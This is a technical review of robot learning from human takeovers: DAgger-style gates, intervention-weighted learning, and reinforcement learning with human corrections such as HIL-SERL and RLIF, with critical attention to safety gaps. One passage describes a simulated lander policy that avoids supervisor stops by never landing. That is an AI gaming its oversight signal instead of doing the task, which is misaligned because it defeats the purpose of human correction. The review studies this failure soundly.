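In a racing simulator with 40 other cars on each training track, a policy trained only on demonstrations drove the test tracks without trouble as long as the gate could call the expert. The expert drove about 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly without the expert.

The expert was a rule-based program with full knowledge of the simulated road, and it could take over instantly, which a person can't do. Zhang and Cho also ran one version in which the network predicted disagreement a second ahead. They report a similar trend and think this makes the method realistic to deploy. A second would not be enough in the robot example above, where the supervisor's reaction and the braking take 1.6 seconds.

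Their measure of disagreement also covers only steering, not braking. A policy that drove straight at a pedestrian would count as agreeing with an expert who steered the same way but braked hard. They say the measure can be changed to suit the task, so this is easy to fix if someone notices the omission.

### Why an ensemble can be confident and wrong

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, added a second condition based on how far the networks in an ensemble differ. The policy may act only if

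‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ,

where ā is the average proposal, a* is the expert's action, σ² is the variance of the proposals, and τ and χ are thresholds. The variance is the doubt that HG-DAgger later used to judge its finished policies.

The second condition, doubt, is needed because the policy can agree with the expert by coincidence. In a simulated pendulum task, Menda and colleagues tested each condition alone, set so that both passed the same share of states. The doubt condition mostly passed states close to the training data, while the disagreement condition passed states scattered all over, including dangerous ones where the policy's output happened to match the expert's. The doubt condition also did better in a simulated running task, though the running score was the only proxy for safety there.

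The method needs the expert's action to compare it with the policy's. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which still uses EnsembleDAgger as its baseline, notes that the expert supplies an action at every time step, which removes the delay of a human decision. But if the expert is human, this brings back the problem of steering without being in control.

Low variance shows that the networks agree, but they can all be wrong. Suppose five networks propose steering angles of 0.29, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31. The variance is only 0.00004, but if the correct angle is −0.50, all five are badly wrong. This can easily happen because the networks usually have the same design and learn from the same demonstrations. If no hand entered the workspace in those demonstrations, the networks may all have learned to ignore the part of the image where a hand would appear.

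Menda and colleagues acknowledge that the doubt condition permits arbitrarily large errors in familiar states. Like HG-DAgger's doubt score, the condition relies on experts keeping their distance from danger, so it is less reliable when the task requires getting close to danger. When a robot feeds someone with a spoon, for example, every demonstration ends near the person's face, so the most delicate part of the movement is also very familiar.

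An ensemble can also raise false alarms. If some demonstrators go left around an obstacle and others go right, the networks may disagree even though both routes are safe. Menda and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the expert mostly has one preferred action in each situation.

### Fewer handovers

A gate with a single threshold tends to switch control back and forth, because the score can dip just below the threshold after the expert takes over, then rise above it again soon after the policy regains control. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) reduces this switching by using two thresholds. The human takes over when the predicted disagreement rises above the first, and hands control back only when the actual disagreement between the policy's actions and the human's falls below a second, lower one.

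They count the cost to the supervisor as

B = L × C + D,

where C is the number of switches between human and robot control, L is the time each switch takes, and D is the time spent driving. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost 20L + 20, whereas two takeovers of ten actions each cost 4L + 20. If the supervisor has to put down other work and walk over to the robot, L dominates.

In three simulated tasks, LazyDAgger cut switches between robot and human control by 46% to 79% compared with SafeDAgger. Hoque and colleagues also tested both gates on a real two-armed ABB YuMi robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth, with the policy fixed and a human available to take over. The robot succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with 21 switches using LazyDAgger's gate, compared with 2 of 10 trials with 53 switches using SafeDAgger's.

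There were only ten trials per method. In both of LazyDAgger's failed trials, the gate didn't trigger a takeover even though the policy's action was far from what the human would have done. SafeDAgger had three failures of the same kind, as expected, since both methods use the same rule for starting a takeover. Across the 20 trials, missed takeovers ruined the task five times, leaving the cloth badly folded.

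Two features of LazyDAgger would need attention near people. During training it adds random noise to the human's actions so that the robot visits a wider range of states, but a supervisor steering an arm away from someone's head needs the arm to go exactly where they steer it. The method also assumes that the task can pause while the human takes over, which is reasonable for cloth on a table, but a person walking past would keep moving during the pause.

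### Novelty, risk and a budget

Disagreement is a poor guide to danger for another reason. A gripper can take many different paths through empty air without any harm, whereas a tiny deviation matters when it is closing on an object. With this in mind, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, dropped disagreement as the reason for starting a takeover and replaced it with two other scores. The human takes over if

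Novelty(s) > δ or Risk(s, a) > β.

Novelty is the variance among an ensemble's predicted actions, averaged over the action's dimensions. Risk is 1 − Q(s, a), where Q is a learned estimate of the discounted probability that the policy will reach its goal after action a in state s. Control returns to the policy when its action is close to the human's and the risk falls below a stricter threshold.

"Risk" here means the risk of task failure. In the earlier cup example, where the arm knocks someone's hand aside but still delivers the cup, Q could be close to 1 and the risk close to zero. Discounting also makes distant goals look risky. With γ at 0.99, a policy certain to succeed in 50 steps has a Q of about 0.61 and so a risk of about 0.39.

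The supervisor sets the thresholds indirectly by choosing a budget α, the share of time steps at which the robot may call for help. The software then sets δ and β so that a fraction α of previously visited states exceeds each threshold. With α = 0.01 and 10,000 past states, the 100 most novel states and the 100 riskiest would have triggered calls.

In a simulated task, ThriftyDAgger's trained policy threaded a ring over a peg without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. ThriftyDAgger also used more human actions, about 44 per successful training episode compared with HG-DAgger's 20, so its better result may partly come from having more human data. In a hardware test, a da Vinci surgical robot routed a cable around four pegs. ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 10, a difference too small to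 show which is better. With a human available to help, both succeeded every time.

Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to look after three simulated robots at once. With ThriftyDAgger, participants played a memory game until a robot requested help, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average. With HG-DAgger, participants watched all three robots continuously, without the game, and the robots completed only 5.1. This is decent evidence that people are poor at triggering takeovers when they have several robots to watch. However, the comparison counts completed tasks, and the simulation included no bystanders whom a robot could hit.

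The budget sets how often the alarm goes off, regardless of how often the robot is in danger. Suppose one state in 100,000 is dangerous, similar to the rate late in the Pong experiment. At α = 0.01, each score flags 1,000 of these states, at most one of which is dangerous. A supervisor who answers hundreds of needless calls in a row may well stop taking them seriously. If the robot moves from an empty laboratory to a busy kitchen, thresholds based on past states may not match the new danger, at least until enough new states have accumulated.

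A budget is a sensible way to get useful corrections without exhausting the supervisor, but it shouldn't also be used as a safety setting.

### Staying inside a tube

Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, dispense with learned doubt altogether. Before training starts, they run the expert many times and compute a reach-tube, which encloses the states the expert is likely to be in at each moment of the task. The expert takes over when the current state is too far from the centre of the tube:

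‖Aₜ(sₜ − cₜ)‖ > β₊ rₜ

Here sₜ is the state at time t, cₜ is the tube's centre, rₜ is its radius, and Aₜ is a matrix that stretches and rotates the tube to fit the data. The policy regains control once the distance falls below β₋rₜ, where β₋ is smaller than β₊. If Aₜ is the identity matrix, the radius is 10 centimetres, β₊ is 0.8 and β₋ is 0.5, the expert takes over at 8 centimetres from the centre and hands back control at 5.

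The main result is that TubeDAgger needs fewer switches. In a simulated running task, it needed 84 on average before the policy could do the task alone, compared with 109 for EnsembleDAgger and 536 for LazyDAgger. For a simulated four-legged robot, the figures were 187, 220 and 242. An appendix gives quite different counts for what looks like the same measurement, with only 10 for the four-legged robot, so the finding that TubeDAgger needs fewer switches is more reliable than the size of the reduction.

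TubeDAgger's policies scored lower than both rivals' in the running and four-legged tasks, and higher in one of the two pendulum tasks, so the results don't quite support Lemmel and colleagues' claim of equal performance. All the tests were in simulation, with trained software as the expert.

With the paper's settings, the tube contains the expert's states with a probability of 80%. This describes where the expert goes, but doesn't guarantee that states inside the tube are safe or that states outside it are dangerous. If the state doesn't include a person's position, the arm can hit someone without leaving the tube. The method also needs to know how far through the task the robot is. A robot that correctly waits ten seconds for someone to pass may end up far from where the tube is by then, and raise a false alarm.

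| Method | What starts a takeover | Where tested |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Predicted disagreement with the expert | Driving simulator |
| EnsembleDAgger | Disagreement, or spread among networks | Simulation |
| LazyDAgger | Predicted disagreement | Simulation; real two-armed robot with cloth |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty, or estimated risk of task failure | Simulation; real surgical robot with cable |
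| TubeDAgger | Distance from the expert's usual states | Simulation |

### Alarms that come too late for a moving person

Most of these gates score the robot's current state. A person about to step into the arm's path may not have changed that state yet. By the time the score crosses the threshold, the supervisor may have too little time to take over.

Suppose the alarm goes off when someone walking towards a moving arm at 1.4 m/s is one metre away. The person would reach the arm in 0.7 seconds even if it stopped immediately. An attentive supervisor with a hand on the button needs 1.1 seconds to make the robot start braking. A supervisor who is busy with a memory game or real work must first look up and understand the scene, which probably takes several seconds. Robot-raised alarms are meant to free people from constant watching, but people who aren't watching take longer to respond.

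The alarm can still be useful if the robot stops by itself and the person only decides what to do next. Saunders and colleagues suggested something similar for unfamiliar situations, in which the system would block the action first and a human would then judge, without hurry, whether it was safe. Stopping can do harm if an arm is holding a hot pan or pressing on someone's hand, but it is usually better than carrying on while the supervisor looks for the controls.

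### Thresholds that limit misses

Ideally, a supervisor would set the miss rate and accept however many false alarms result. Saunders and colleagues did this informally, choosing a threshold low enough that the Blocker should miss no catastrophes and accepting that it would also block some harmless actions.

Conformal prediction, a general statistical technique, can guarantee a limit on how often the alarm misses dangerous moments. It sets the threshold at the lowest alarm score among n recorded dangerous moments, and the alarm misses any moment that scores below it. If a new dangerous moment comes from the same source as the recorded ones, the probability of a miss is at most 1/(n + 1). Keeping that probability to 1% requires at least 99 recorded dangerous moments, and keeping it to 0.1% requires at least 999.

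The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. If the gate's score for one of the recorded moments was ordinary, the threshold will be so low that the alarm goes off almost constantly. The guarantee also covers only whether the alarm goes off, not when, so each recorded moment has to be early enough for someone to act.

The condition about the source is hard to meet when the policy changes every few minutes, as it did in the bit-insertion session, because each new version may go wrong in a different way. Dangerous moments recorded in an empty laboratory are also a weak guide to those in a kitchen with children. The method needs recordings of dangerous moments, which a system like Gu and colleagues' discards.

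## What a learner can extract from a takeover

HG-DAgger trains on the supervisor's driving but ignores when they took over and when they handed back control. This timing is also informative, because it shows when the supervisor left the policy alone, decided that it needed help, and judged that it could carry on. Several methods train on these decisions, so the policy depends on the supervisor's judgement as well as their driving.

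### Four parts of one log

Suppose a policy is controlling a robot arm that is carrying a mug to a shelf, and it chooses ten actions a second. The arm moves correctly for six seconds, then starts to drift towards a glass. Two seconds later the supervisor takes over, spends two seconds steering the mug clear, and hands back control. The policy finishes the job in another two seconds.

The log contains 120 actions. The first 60 are robot actions that nobody objected to, the next 20 are robot actions just before the takeover, the following 20 are human actions, and the last 20 are robot actions after hand-back.

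HG-DAgger keeps the 20 human actions and discards the other 100. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, note that this can teach a policy to correct its mistakes rather than avoid them. The arm might still drift towards the glass every time and then steer away. That is tolerable with a glass, but drifting towards a person's face is dangerous even if the arm then steers away.

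### Copying some actions more than others

A simple way to use the rest of the log is to copy the robot's actions as well, but with less weight. Weighted behavioural cloning looks for the policy π that maximises the average of

w(s, a) · log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action a in situation s, and w is the weight of that example.

Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which Mandlekar and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives half the total weight to interventions and half to everything else. In the mug log, a sixth of the actions are human, so each gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ (1/6) = 3, and each robot action gets 0.5 ÷ (5/6) = 0.6. But the policy copies the 20 actions that moved the mug towards the glass as much as the 80 good ones.

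Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, fix this with a system called Sirius. It sorts the data into four classes: demonstrations, interventions, ordinary robot actions, and robot actions shortly before an intervention. Each example in class c gets the weight

w = P*(c) / P(c)

where P(c) is the share of the data in that class and P*(c) is the share the developers want it to have. Interventions get half, pre-intervention actions get zero, demonstrations keep their natural share, and ordinary robot actions get what is left. In the mug log, which has no demonstrations, the weights are 3 for the human actions, 0 for the 20 actions before the takeover and 0.75 for the other robot actions. Actions after hand-back count as ordinary robot actions.

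The pre-intervention class covers 15 actions, or about two seconds, because Liu and colleagues' operator took that long on average to react to a mistake. This delay also matters for safety. If the stopping-distance example in the previous section allowed two seconds instead of 1.1, the robot would travel 2.25 metres before stopping, rather than 1.35. The operator probably spent some of the two seconds waiting to see whether a small mistake would matter, so people may react faster to an obvious danger.

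Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on a real arm with two tasks. In one, the arm fitted two gears onto their shafts. In the other, it opened a drawer, put a coffee pod in a holder and closed the drawer. They report that after three rounds of deployment and retraining, Sirius improved on earlier methods by 27% on the real robot, compared with 8% in simulation. The share of human actions also fell from round to round, and by more than with IWR.

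The real-robot evidence is thin. Liu and colleagues trained each method once, picked the best of five versions in short trials, and ran 32 trials of that version. A policy that succeeds in 24 of 32 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 57% to 88%. The simulations support the weighting rule more directly. Policies performed worse when interventions had more or less than half the weight, or when the actions before a takeover counted as ordinary robot actions.

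Every attempt in Sirius eventually succeeds with the operator's help, so the data contains no complete failures. Liu and colleagues tried a reinforcement-learning method on the same data, but it couldn't learn useful values. They suspect that the nature of the deployment data is the cause.

Sirius can also save memory by deleting the attempts with the fewest interventions first. In simulation, keeping 500 attempts this way worked as well as keeping all of them, even in a task with more than 3,000. The rule keeps attempts in which a supervisor noticed something wrong, but a near miss that nobody noticed is among the first deleted because it looks like a perfect attempt.

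### Silence as approval

A weight of zero removes a bad action from training but doesn't teach the policy to avoid it. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), published by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues in 2020, treats a takeover as an objection to what the robot had just been doing, and silence as approval. It learns a cost Q(s, a) for each action in each situation. In simplified form, with B as the most that the supervisor will tolerate, the cost should satisfy three conditions:

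- Q(s, a) ≤ B for robot actions that nobody objected to
- Q(s, a) > B for robot actions just before a takeover
- Q(s, a_H) ≤ Q(s, a′) for the human's action a_H and any alternative a′

The loss grows with the size of each violation. If B is 1, an unopposed action with an estimated cost of 1.4 adds 0.4 to the loss, and an action with an estimated cost of 0.7 just before a takeover adds 0.3. PVP4Real, which a later section covers, also learns values from human takeovers.

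Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, object that these methods use the timing of interventions without modelling why people intervene. In their example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because an accident would be worse. The person must also decide before seeing the robot's next action, so the decision depends on what they expect the robot to do.

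In their model, the probability of a takeover, when the person would choose action a, is

Φ( ln π_H(a) − E[ln π_H(a′)] − c )

where π_H gives the probability that the person would choose each action, and a′ is the action they expect from the robot. E averages over the possibilities for a′, Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution, and c is the effort of intervening. The full probability averages this over the person's possible actions.

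Suppose the person would choose their own action with probability 0.6 and the expected robot action with probability 0.05. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by about 2.5, and with c = 1 the chance of a takeover is about 93%. If the person would choose the expected robot action with probability 0.3, the chance drops to 38%. If intervening is harder and c = 3, the chance in the first case is only 30%. A supervisor who has to put on a headset before intervening will therefore let more bad actions pass.

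During training, the policy stands in for π_H and a second network learns what the person expects of the robot. The loss is

J = λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂

with λ at 0.5. J₁ penalises wrong predictions of whether the person intervened, at every step, and J₂ is ordinary copying of the human's actions. Each step without an intervention therefore also teaches the policy something.

In simulation, Korkmaz and Bıyık gave MILE 15 episodes and let the other methods collect the same number of interventions. MILE was best or joint best on all four tasks, though methods that copy the human became competitive once they also had expert demonstrations. Korkmaz and Bıyık also ran a real-robot task and a study with people, but the simulated supervisor was software that intervened according to MILE's own formula. Real supervisors won't fit the formula as closely, so the size of MILE's advantage is less certain than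 the general idea.

### When the only signal is a stop

Anyone near a robot can press an emergency stop, even if they don't know how to drive the arm. A stop shows that something was wrong, but not what the robot should have done. Pronovost and colleagues study this case under the name Robust Intervention Learning.

Giving a policy a reward of −1 for each stop and 0 otherwise isn't enough, because the policy can avoid stops without doing its task. Pronovost and colleagues show this with a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor stops it when it descends too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid stops, using RLIF (covered in the next section), learned to stay away from the ground, so it was never stopped but also never landed. A robot arm could similarly avoid stops by staying away from the table.

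Their remedy is to keep the new policy close to an earlier one that already knows something about the task. At each step the policy's score is

−φ(s, a) − ω · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where φ is the probability of a stop, KL measures how far the new policy π has moved from the earlier policy π₀, and ω sets how much that matters. For a single decision, the best new policy makes each action's probability proportional to π₀(a) · exp(−φ(a)/ω).

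Suppose the earlier policy descends fast with probability 0.6, descends slowly with probability 0.3 and hovers with probability 0.1. The supervisor always stops a fast descent and never stops the other two. With ω = 0.2, the new probabilities are about 0.01, 0.74 and 0.25. Slow descent is still three times as likely as hovering because the new policy keeps that ratio from the earlier one. Without an earlier policy, the two would be equally likely.

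In simulation this method did consistently better than RLIF, especially when the stops carried little information. It also worked when stops came late, had no cause, or were missing. But the earlier policy has to contain knowledge of the task. When Pronovost and colleagues started from a policy trained only to avoid stops, which succeeded nearly half the time, their method barely changed it. They had no human subjects.

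The policy is also penalised for being stopped rather than for being dangerous. If the supervisor can't see the robot's left side, a near miss there brings no penalty. Training could even favour dangerous movements on that side if they finish the task sooner.

### Getting more out of a short recovery

In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025) measured how useful a recovery is for training compared with a complete demonstration. A diffusion policy produces actions by refining random noise in steps. While the policy runs, the software keeps a short buffer of recent camera images and robot positions, which it saves with the recovery when the operator pulls a trigger to take over. The policy therefore trains on the situation leading up to the mistake, but doesn't copy the robot's actions there.

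They started with 20 demonstrations per task and then added either complete demonstrations or takeovers. These are the results over ten trials, with the two percentages in a cell referring to a wrist camera and a camera overlooking the scene:

| Training data | Rice moved in 45 seconds | Pen in box | Folding trousers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 demonstrations | 19.8 g | 60%, 40% | 57.5%, 45% |
| 20 demonstrations, 20 takeovers | 35.4 g | 100%, 90% | 70%, 70% |
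| 60 demonstrations | 41.0 g | 60%, 70% | 70%, 70% |
| 20 demonstrations, 40 takeovers | 49.2 g | 90%, 100% | 82.5%, 80% |

Policies trained on takeovers outperformed those trained on demonstrations in every comparison of equal size, even though the largest takeover dataset for the rice task had 46% less recorded motion than the 60 demonstrations. With ten trials per policy, some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but the pattern across three tasks is convincing. The 46% reduction doesn't account for the time the operator spent watching, which is most of a supervisor's work.

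In Moletta and colleagues' system, releasing the trigger returns control to the policy. This is worrying because an operator who drops the controller in fright restarts the unfinished policy. Many machines instead have a switch that stops them when the operator lets go.

Two methods from 2026 are designed to need even fewer takeovers. Policy-Calibrated DAgger creates extra training examples by placing the robot at positions near a recorded recovery and calculating movements that lead back to it. Wang and Kantor report an average gain of 2.8 percentage points over HG-DAgger across five rounds in a flat simulated task with obstacles. In a more realistic simulation of an arm reaching for an engine lever, Policy-Calibrated DAgger succeeded 68.8% of the time after one round, compared with 57.4% for HG-DAgger.

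HG-DAgger did no better than plain cloning in the engine task, because most failures were collisions within the first second and takeovers covered few of them. The supervisor was planning software, and a person would hardly have reacted within that second. The method also discards any takeover shorter than the sequence of actions the policy predicts at once. A policy that predicts about 1.7 seconds at a time, like the one in the bit-insertion session, would learn nothing from a quick tug that protected someone's fingers.

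*OopsieRecover* describes a system that leaves the VLA unchanged and learns a rule from each kind of correction. The supervisor takes over and describes the reason in words, such as keeping the mug clear of the coffee machine. A model that processes images and text then writes a cost function of the form

C = C_gate · (C_correction + λ · C_task)

The gate is 1 when the correction applies, for example while the robot is placing the mug, and 0 otherwise. The correction term rises as the mug gets too close to the machine, and the task term keeps the robot working towards its goal. The software accepts the function only if its average score is higher just before the takeover than during the recovery or just after hand-back. Few other methods make specific use of the hand-back part of the log. When the score later passes a threshold, the software samples several movements from the VLA and chooses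 the one with the lowest predicted cost.

In a simulated coffee-mug task, eight corrections raised success to 84%, while a version of HG-DAgger given at least as many corrections reached 28%. On real robots, average progress through the task was 61.0%, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In another test, researchers steered the robot towards a steam handle in ten new scenes, and a rule learned from one correction prevented the collision every time. With only ten trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

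These tests were about objects, so they don't show whether the same kind of rule would work for a human hand. The system also has to choose one of the movements it samples, even if none of them is safe, so near people it would need the option of stopping.

### Adding a correction to a running policy

A takeover can jolt the robot. Suppose the policy is moving an arm to the right at 0.3 m/s when an operator takes over with a command to move left at 0.1 m/s. The commanded velocity changes by 0.4 m/s in a single step, and it may jump again when the operator hands back control.

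A residual correction avoids this by adding the human's input to the policy's action:

executed action = policy's action + Δ

The correction Δ starts at zero when the person begins to push, grows as they push harder, and returns to zero when they let go. Compliant residual DAgger, by Xu, Hou and colleagues, works this way on an arm that yields to a push. TRANSIC, a method for adapting policies trained in simulation to real robots, also keeps the original policy and trains a second one to add corrections. According to Wang and Kantor, residual interventions also keep the robot near the states that the policy reaches by itself, but the human then has to work to stay close to the policy.

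Residual corrections are weak as a safety measure because the policy keeps commanding the arm while the operator corrects it. To hold the arm still in the example, the operator must supply exactly −0.3 m/s, and a larger correction if the policy speeds up. Residual corrections suit small adjustments, but the supervisor still needs a separate stop that overrides the policy completely.

The recorded Δ is also meaningful only relative to the policy that was running at the time. If a later version moves at 0.1 m/s and the learner adds the old correction of −0.3 m/s, the arm moves backwards at 0.2 m/s. Developers can avoid this by leaving the original policy unchanged or by storing the complete executed action.

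### Supervisors who are late, cautious or different

The table shows how the main methods treat the four parts of the log.

| Method | No objection | Just before takeover | Human's recovery | After hand-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Discarded | Discarded | Copied | Discarded |
| IWR | Copied | Copied | Copied with extra weight | Copied |
| EIL | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Best available | Acceptable |
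| Sirius | Copied | Discarded | Copied with extra weight | Copied |
| MILE | Acceptable | Acceptable | Copied | Acceptable |
| Learning from stops | No penalty | Penalty at the stop | None | None |
| OopsieRecover | Not used | Example of the fault | Example of the remedy | Example of the remedy |

Most of these entries assume that people intervene promptly, consistently and only when needed. *Q-OIL* (2026) tested this assumption with eight participants who knew how to teleoperate robots. They supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it trained, and tended to take over when progress stalled. Every participant's interventions took longer than their demonstrations, relative to the shortest way of doing the task. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. When takeovers are rare, the human's actions can easily end up with five times the weight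 of the robot's, which seems hard to justify given these results.

The finding about stalls also matters for learning about harm, because most of the takeovers in a log may be responses to a slow robot rather than a dangerous one. Nobody was at risk in the simulation, so we can't tell from it how the same people would behave with a child in the room.

When a supervisor takes over late, the learner treats some bad actions as good examples. If the supervisor in the mug log had reacted after three seconds instead of two, Sirius would have discarded the last two seconds before the takeover and copied the first ten actions of the drift. MILE doesn't allow for reaction time, so it counts the whole drift as acceptable. In the Tempe crash, the car's software detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the operator grabbed the wheel only after an alert about 0.2 seconds before impact.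 Discarding the last two seconds before the takeover would still have left more than three seconds of driving towards her that a learner would treat as acceptable.

Cautious takeovers cause the opposite error, and the harm depends on the method. Sirius only loses some good robot actions, whereas EIL and the methods that penalise stops teach the policy to avoid them. Recording the reason for each takeover, as *OopsieRecover* does, lets developers distinguish takeovers prompted by a passer-by from those prompted by a crooked grasp. This is a better solution than asking supervisors to wait longer to get cleaner data, which would be wrong.

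Differences between supervisors are harder to fix. Liu and colleagues used one operator per task, and warn that the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk. Suppose one supervisor takes over whenever the arm comes within 20 centimetres of a person, and another waits until 5. The first supervisor's logs contain no robot actions at 10 centimetres, because the policy never gets that close, and the second supervisor doesn't intervene at that distance. The combined logs therefore contain takeovers at 20 centimetres but none at 10, so a learner that treats the absence of a takeover as approval could rate the closer position as safer.

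## Reinforcement learning with a person correcting the robot

A policy that copies corrections can't get much better than the person who made them. If the operator takes eight seconds to push a memory module into its slot, the policy learns to take about eight seconds too, hesitations included. Copying corrections can even make a policy worse. In *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a VLA plugged in a phone charger in 90% of trials before further training to copy an operator's corrections, and in only 63% afterward.

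Reinforcement learning doesn't have this ceiling, because the reward depends on the result, not on how a person would have achieved it. But unaided trial and error works badly on a real robot. With a reward only for success, an attempt that misses the slot by a millimetre scores the same as one that misses by a metre, so the policy gets no signal about how to improve until it succeeds by luck. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports trying this on three tasks, and the policy never succeeded at any of them. Meanwhile, the arm makes more or less random movements. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) warns that these can damage the robot or hit things around it.

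When a person corrects a robot during reinforcement learning, the corrections keep its exploration near states from which it can succeed. The reward determines which actions are worth repeating, whether the robot or the person chose them.

### HIL-SERL, step by step

Luo and colleagues' system, HIL-SERL, trains a separate policy for each task:

1. An operator drives the robot through the task about ten times and presses a button when it is complete. This takes around five minutes and yields about 200 images of success and 1,000 of anything else. A neural network learns to tell them apart and then supplies the reward, 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise.
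2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a store of human data, the demo buffer.
3. The policy starts practising at ten actions a second. Its experience goes into a second store, the RL buffer.
4. The operator watches and takes over with a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that moves the arm when pushed or twisted. The human's actions go into both buffers, and the policy's own actions only into the RL buffer.
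5. While the robot runs, a learner draws half of each training batch from each buffer, updates the policy and periodically sends the new version to the robot.

Drawing equally from both buffers gives the human data extra influence. If the demo buffer holds 2,000 steps and the RL buffer 20,000, the learner uses each demonstration step about ten times as often as each robot step.

The learner doesn't simply copy the human data, though. It trains a critic, Q(s, a), to estimate the return from taking action a in state s. For each recorded step, it moves Q(s, a) towards

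r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the current policy would take there. The policy then shifts towards actions with a higher Q. A clumsy correction can therefore help the policy to find success early in training without remaining its model afterwards.

The discount γ also rewards speed. For the memory module, γ was 0.97 per step. A policy trained with HG-DAgger took 8.3 seconds, or 83 steps, so a success was worth about 0.08 at the start. HIL-SERL's policy took 4.8 seconds, so a success was worth about 0.23. Speed is useful in a factory, but such a reward does not encourage the policy to slow down when a hand is nearby.

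Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, giving both the same number of episodes and roughly the same number of interventions. For the last two tasks in the table, they instead compared HIL-SERL with a policy trained to imitate ordinary demonstrations, using 50 for the first task and 200 for the second.

| Task | Training (hours) | Success, copying | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, copying and HIL-SERL |
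|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory module | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3, 4.8 |
| Solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 100% | 6.7, 3.3 |
| USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4, 6.7 |
| Cable into clip | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2, 4.2 |
| IKEA shelf (three panels) | 1 to 2 each | 35% to 79% | 100% | 5.0 to 8.9, 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3, 8.8 |
| Handover between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% | 16.1, 13.6 |
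| Timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1, 7.2 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% | not given |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% | 3.9, 3.8 |

Each policy had 100 trials, so even a policy that never failed could have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. Still, the results are strong evidence that learning from reward and corrections can beat imitation, at least in narrow conditions. The starting positions varied by a few centimetres at most, and Luo and colleagues didn't test the policies in unstructured surroundings.

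The corrections mattered a lot in some tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the same learner reached 48% on the memory module and 0% on the dashboard, but it reached 100% on pan flipping, where the policy mostly has to repeat one well-timed movement.

Luo and colleagues found that training went faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against repeatedly using long takeovers that end in success, because these make the critic's estimates too high. This is presumably because the critic attributes the person's successes to the policy. An operator who is protecting someone can't keep takeovers short just to help training, so a system for use around people should probably be able to leave those takeovers out of training.

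### Who was near the robot

HIL-SERL has two safeguards, the operator with the SpaceMouse and a compliant controller underneath the policy. In most tasks, the policy sets a target position, and the controller pulls the gripper towards it like a damped spring. A distant target would produce a large force, so the controller limits the distance between the gripper and the target. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of one centimetre, for example, the spring can pull with at most 10 newtons. Luo and colleagues added the limit to prevent hard collisions and damage during contact. A later section discusses whether force limits protect people.

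Neither layer was fully present in the Jenga and pan-flipping tasks, because the policy commands forces directly, without the spring, and Luo and colleagues considered interventions impractical during such fast movements. A person also reset the Jenga scene by hand after each 20-step attempt. The training data contain 10,000 steps, so someone must have reached into the workspace about 500 times.

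People also reset four other tasks by hand. In later robustness tests, they moved the motherboard and forced grippers open while trained policies were running. Luo and colleagues don't mention fencing, an emergency stop, or any procedure for keeping the arm still while someone's hands are within its reach, and they don't discuss bystanders.

### Using the takeover as the reward

HIL-SERL needs a success classifier for every task. *RLIF* (2023) avoids this by giving the policy a negative reward when the expert intervenes. In its simplest form, the reward is −1 at the step where an intervention begins and 0 at every other step.

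The critic spreads this penalty backwards over the actions that led to the takeover. With γ at 0.95, an action five steps before a takeover has a value of about −0.77, and one 20 steps before it about −0.36. The policy learns to avoid the actions that lead up to a mistake, which is an advantage over copying the recovery. But it also gains a little by delaying a takeover, even an unavoidable one.

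The person doesn't have to be good at driving the robot, because the reward depends only on when they step in. But the method assumes that people are more likely to intervene when the policy is doing badly. If a supervisor takes over at random, the penalties contain no information about the task. If they step in only when there is danger, the policy can end up like the lunar lander that hovered and never landed. HIL-SERL's policy would gain nothing from hovering, since it earns a reward only for finishing the task.

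*RLIF*'s discussion suggests that practice under expert oversight may still be fairly safe, as with a car that has a safety driver. That example is not very reassuring, because the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had a safety driver. The paper leaves the safety problems of exploration to future work.

### RECAP and π*0.6

Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, from November 2025, is a large VLA trained with reward and corrections. Its training method, RECAP, first trains a value function on successful and failed runs. It then uses the value function to help judge each recorded action by its advantage, or how much better things went than expected.

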